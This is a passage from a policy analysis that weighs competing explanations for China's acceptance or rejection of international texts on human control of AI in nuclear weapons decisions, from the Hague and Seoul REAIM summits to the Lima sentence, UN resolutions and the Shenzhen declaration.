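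Pakistan's endorsement of the Blueprint is a problem for both answers. Pakistan did not write the broad wording, and its arsenal is much smaller than China's, so it should have at least as much reason for secrecy. Yet it did not withhold its support until a year later, on resolution 80/23. Pakistan apparently saw little risk in the broad wording until a text also asked governments to publish their policies.

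## Where the explanations conflict and what the record shows

No single explanation of China's conduct predicts every episode. The table shows what each would predict if it were China's only motive. "Join" means China would sign, endorse, affirm or vote for the text, and a dash means the explanation gives no clear answer. No draft AI clause for Shenzhen is public, so the predictions there are for a short pledge that humans will decide on nuclear use. The no-first-use row uses the strict version of that explanation, in which China withholds AI pledges until it gets the no-first-use promise it wants. Freedom of action and secrecy have separate rows because their predictions for Seoul differ.

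| Explanation | 2022 | The Hague | Seoul | Lima | 80/23 | A Coruña | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Stay out | Stay out (wrong) | Stay out | Join | Join (wrong) | Stay out | Join |
| Bargaining | Stay out | – | Stay out | Join | Stay out | – | Join |
| No-first-use first | Stay out | – | Stay out | Stay out (wrong) | Stay out | – | Stay out |
| Freedom of action | Stay out | Join | Stay out | Join | Stay out | Join (wrong) | Join |
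| Secrecy | Stay out | Join | Join (wrong) | Join | Stay out | Join (wrong) | Join |
| **What China did** | Not a party | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Affirmed | Abstained | Did not endorse | Issued a text without AI |

The bargaining explanation has no clear mistakes in the table, partly because it makes no prediction in the two cases marked with dashes. If China is saving its nuclear promise for Washington, that gives it no reason to accept or decline a text without one. The table also omits the episode that fits this explanation least well, Xi's state visit in September 2026, when the two presidents agreed on AI talks but published nothing on human control of nuclear weapons.

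Seoul drew the most headlines, but four of the five explanations predict that China would stay out, so it does little to distinguish between them. Lima and A Coruña are more useful. Lima counts against the view that China strictly requires a no-first-use commitment, and A Coruña counts against any view that the nuclear clause alone explains why China stays out.

Another possible explanation combines two motives: China dislikes the broad wording and also came to view REAIM less favorably after The Hague. This fits every column except perhaps Shenzhen and may be true, but two motives and a change in attitude could explain almost any record this short.

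### Is China an outlier?

China stands out only by comparison with the Western nuclear powers and Pakistan. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint, and China was among the five that did not. Russia has endorsed none of the group texts on military AI that China declined, nor the Hague text, which China endorsed. In 2025 Russia voted against both resolution 80/23 and the broader resolution 80/58, while China opposed neither.

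Russia's absence from the REAIM texts is weaker evidence than China's, however, because the organisers did not invite Russia to the first two summits. China sent a delegation to Seoul, saw the text and declined to endorse it. Singling China out for that decision is therefore better supported than listing the two countries' absences together.

By 2026 the United States' position had become harder to explain than China's. It endorsed the first two REAIM texts, but then voted against both UN resolutions and did not endorse the third REAIM text. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), an opinion article, calls the United States and China "the only two players that matter" and dismisses the 35 governments that signed, apparently in A Coruña. That goes too far, because the endorsers now include France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, each of which could cause a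 catastrophe with the weapons it already has.

China is therefore somewhere in the middle of the nuclear-armed states. Its record is unusual because it has affirmed human control with its main rival and repeated the affirmation in its own report, but has never joined a multilateral text that contains the principle. That record is inconsistent with general hostility to such pledges.

### Source or wording

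China's choice is fairly clear on seven texts about military AI or human control. It accepted the Hague Call to Action, the Lima sentence and, apparently, resolution 80/58. It did not endorse the US political declaration of November 2023, the Seoul Blueprint or the A Coruña text, and it abstained on resolution 80/23.

One possible rule is that China accepts texts that it helped write or that came through the UN, and declines all others. This matches China's response in five of the seven cases; the exceptions are the Hague text and resolution 80/23. A simpler rule, that China declines whatever the United States or its allies drafted, matches only four, because China accepted resolution 80/58, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored.

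Now suppose that China accepts every text except those that extend human control beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule also correctly predicts China's response to five texts, but not to the US declaration or the A Coruña text, neither of which has a nuclear clause.

Wording and source are tied as explanations overall, but wording fits better among the three texts that have a clause on human control. China accepted the narrow wording in Lima and withheld support from the wider wordings of the Blueprint and resolution 80/23. Judging by the source of the text would wrongly predict China's position on the resolution. The history of the Lima sentence adds a little more support for wording, since Washington had asked for a commitment like its own broad one and got the narrow wording instead.

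But there are only three texts, and Lima was both the only one with the narrow wording and the only one China helped to write. The public record shows no group of governments offering China the narrow wording, and no failed attempt by Washington to get the broad wording into a joint text with Beijing. Either case would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of China's role in drafting. China's April 2026 report to the NPT parties helps slightly, because it repeated the narrow wording to a large audience. But China was speaking only for itself, so the report does not show that it would accept the same words in a group text.

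Chinese readers may also care less than Western analysts about the difference in wording. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the Lima consensus as the principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control". That is broader than the sentence in the White House summary, which covers only the decision to use them. If officials read Lima in the same way, they may not have refused the Blueprint over the words "informing and executing". A university centre's paraphrase is weak evidence of what the Foreign Ministry thinks, but it shows how easily paraphrasing can change the scope of the promise.

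### Does the abstention count against the authorship view?

The record counts against the explanation that China objects to American authorship, though how much depends on the version of that explanation. If it were right, China should have found Mexico's draft easier to support than resolution 80/58, which two US allies had sponsored, but it apparently found the resolution easier to support.

A milder version holds that China prefers the UN as a venue but still judges each text on its content. The abstention is weaker evidence against this version, because China may have disliked the content but not wanted to oppose a UN text sponsored largely by developing countries. However, India and Pakistan also abstained, and nobody explains their votes by a Chinese-style preference for UN rule-making. Respect for the venue could explain why China did not vote no, but it doesn't explain why China did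 not vote yes.

China's choice to abstain rather than vote no may be weaker evidence than it seems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, so China would have been the only one if it had. Abstaining was also the easiest way to avoid a quarrel with either the sponsors or the other nuclear powers. Every explanation except authorship gives reason to expect that China would withhold its support, but none of these gives a strong reason to expect an abstention rather than a no vote.

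### What Shenzhen shows

AI in nuclear command was reportedly on the draft agenda, but this does not establish that a draft text ever included a clause on it, so it is possible that nobody removed one.

The outcome is not evidence about China if Russia objected, the Trump administration lost interest, or officials ran out of time. If China objected, it would have refused to repeat a sentence it had given to the NPT parties seven months earlier, which would seriously weaken both the bargaining view and the freedom-of-action view. This is the least likely possibility, given how recently China had repeated the sentence. According to Fakti.bg, the discussions concerned rules to prevent automated decisions on nuclear use, which is close to the narrow wording.

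The declaration's content makes the absence of a sentence on human control harder to explain. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, argues that nearly every commitment in it either protects the three leaders from accountability, promises more fuel or recycles an old vow. A sentence on human control would also have been an old vow, and one that required little of them. Either one of the three had a definite reason to keep it out, or none of them cared enough to put it in.

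Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reported that Chinese state media and the Kremlin had released the text but the White House had not yet published anything. This might mean that Beijing and Moscow did most of the drafting, or only that their press offices were quicker, so the order of publication doesn't establish who was responsible.

The Shenzhen declaration is modest evidence against the idea that China is eager to spread the principle of human control whenever it can write the text itself. China was the host and one of three authors, yet the declaration omits the principle. It also omits a no-first-use pledge, so there is no sign that China traded one for the other.

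### How far the record can be trusted

Only five of the table's seven columns show China accepting or declining a known text on military AI or human control. The other two cover the three Western powers' 2022 paper and the Shenzhen declaration. There is no sign that the three powers invited China to join their paper, and the declaration may never have had an AI clause. Two of the five remaining texts have no nuclear clause.

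These five cases are not independent. The Blueprint copied its key sentence from the three-power statement, the A Coruña text built on the Blueprint, and resolution 80/23 quoted the Lima sentence. The same ministry in Beijing presumably handled all of them. If officials decided in 2024 that China was finished with REAIM documents, its choice at A Coruña only repeated its choice at Seoul and should not count as a second piece of evidence.

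Governments also accept or decline whole documents. Delegations at the UN did vote separately on two paragraphs of Mexico's draft, but not on the one demanding human control. China may have abstained because of that paragraph, the request to publish doctrine, or something in the preamble.

China has said little about its reasons, and outsiders know its explanation of the vote on resolution 80/23 mostly through a one-line summary. Readers would need to treat even a full explanation with caution, because diplomats choose reasons that sound respectable to their audience.

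It is also easy to write an explanation that fits events that have already happened. The authorship view deserves some credit because Arthur Herman proposed it in the week of the Seoul summit, before the later events. It fitted Lima and A Coruña but not resolution 80/23.

### Would an endorsement change anything?

There is a serious case that reaffirming human control would have practical effects. Tsinghua CISS says that the Lima consensus "drew a clear red line" on the military use of AI. If the Chinese and American militaries both treat it as a red line, an officer or company that proposes automating a launch decision has to argue against something the president has said. Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) argued that he could build on a reaffirmation of human control by moving talks on AI in nuclear operations to working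 level, where experts could deal with the details.

The Lima sentence seems to have had some influence. Mexico quoted it in its resolution, and China chose to repeat it in 2026. Brookings (2025) reports that, before the presidents adopted the principle, American and Chinese experts in its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University had found common ground on keeping humans in control of launch decisions. This doesn't prove that the experts influenced the presidents, but supporters of such talks hope they will have that effect.

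Perry World House also argues that because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, rules agreed now would apply to systems that will still be changing for years. Some standards and testing practices for AI are already public because companies developed them, so governments could refer to these in an agreement without exposing classified programmes.

The sceptical case starts with the United States, which has made the broad promise since 2022. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. An earlier commander had said in October 2024 that AI gave his forces a "decision advantage". The promise did not stop AI from spreading through the command that would carry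 out a nuclear order. The remarks concern data analysis, so they do not show that anyone broke the promise, but it is hard to name a system that the promise has stopped the United States from building.

A pledge that used the narrow wording would restrict even less. Shanahan explains that US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, meaning the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from the wider NC3 enterprise that supports it. The Lima sentence concerns the president's authority, while AI is being introduced mostly in the supporting systems.

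Checking compliance would also be difficult. A RealClearWire article calls for Trump to get Xi's "verbal commitment" in writing and verify it as rigorously as warhead counts once were. The commitment is already in writing, though not in a joint document. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but software that requires human approval during an inspection could be changed to run without it the next day, and no government is likely to let foreigners examine its nuclear command systems.

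The talks that Lima was supposed to open have been slow to start. According to CNAS, China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Xi and Trump met in South Korea in October 2025, but they did not discuss it in depth and nothing had followed by May 2026. The change of president in Washington is probably part of the reason. Another is that neither government is well organised to handle AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both lack the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop and carry out AI agreements. At the first official AI dialogue in May 2024, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. AI is formally a responsibility of the ministry's arms control department, according to The Straits Times, while Washington has no single equivalent.

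Chinese endorsement of the Blueprint would probably have changed little inside China's nuclear forces, but it would have given other governments a sentence to quote when they asked Beijing how its officers check a warning. That would have been somewhat useful, and more so than the Lima sentence, which does not cover warnings. How much more useful depends on whether the two sides can agree on what "control" means.

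### The Brookings and Fudan proposals

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue tried to answer that question in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings gives an American perspective, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gives a Chinese one. According to The Straits Times, their proposals deal as much with attacks on nuclear command systems as with the launch of nuclear weapons.

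Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack would have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the operation. None of the human-control statements since 2022 deals directly with this danger, because they concern how a state runs its own nuclear forces.

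Besides his red lines on nuclear use and nuclear command systems, Jiang wants to protect energy, finance and healthcare, and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. The hotline would let one side tell the other that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But calls on it could go unanswered. Carla Freeman has questioned how useful existing crisis lines are, since Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023.

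Jiang's most relevant proposal here is the shared definition of "meaningful human control". The experts' own experience suggests that agreeing on one would be hard. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams saw a need for parallel glossaries, one by each side, so that each could understand precisely what the other meant. These are useful, but they don't provide a shared definition. Four months before his September proposal, Jiang wrote that defining meaningful human control in practice would need more research on real military applications.

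A workable definition would have to cover each step of the nuclear decision. Su and colleagues point out that some governments have already described parts of their own decision process. The United States mentions the defense secretary's approval of nuclear plans and the advice of senior officials, India describes a political council that alone can authorise use, and Russian doctrine refers to the receipt of data on missile launches. The two sides could list such steps and agree, for each one, whether a person must act, must be able to intervene, or need only review the system beforehand. This would not require them to reveal which sensors or programs they use.

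Such an exercise would also help show why China declined the Blueprint. If Beijing accepted a definition that covered the checking of warnings, it would be hard to argue that it had declined in order to protect the use of AI for that purpose. A refusal would be less conclusive, because the proposals also cover cyberattacks, which China might have separate reasons not to address.

### What would separate the explanations

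Several developments would do more to settle the matter than another reading of the existing texts.

- A P5 statement in the narrow wording. If China joined, the strict no-first-use view would be in even more trouble, and so would the idea that China saves the promise for US presidents. If China alone refused, wording would no longer explain its record, because it has accepted those words before.
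- A UN text that China helps to draft. Chinese support for the broad wording in such a text would be strong evidence for authorship. If China insisted on the narrow wording even with the pen in its hand, freedom of action would look more likely.
- A new General Assembly resolution without the request to publish doctrine. A Chinese vote in favour would suggest that secrecy had been the problem in 2025, especially if the demand for human control over NC3 stayed the same.
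- A joint statement with the United States in the broad wording. This would show that China can accept those words in the right company, and would favour bargaining, particularly if Washington gave something identifiable in return.
- A draft of the Shenzhen declaration, or a reliable account of who objected to what.

These would still need careful reading, because texts differ in several respects at once. The clearest test would change only one feature, for example by offering the five nuclear-weapon states the exact Lima sentence and nothing else. The easiest evidence to obtain is China's full explanation of its vote on Mexico's draft, which needs wider circulation but no new diplomacy.
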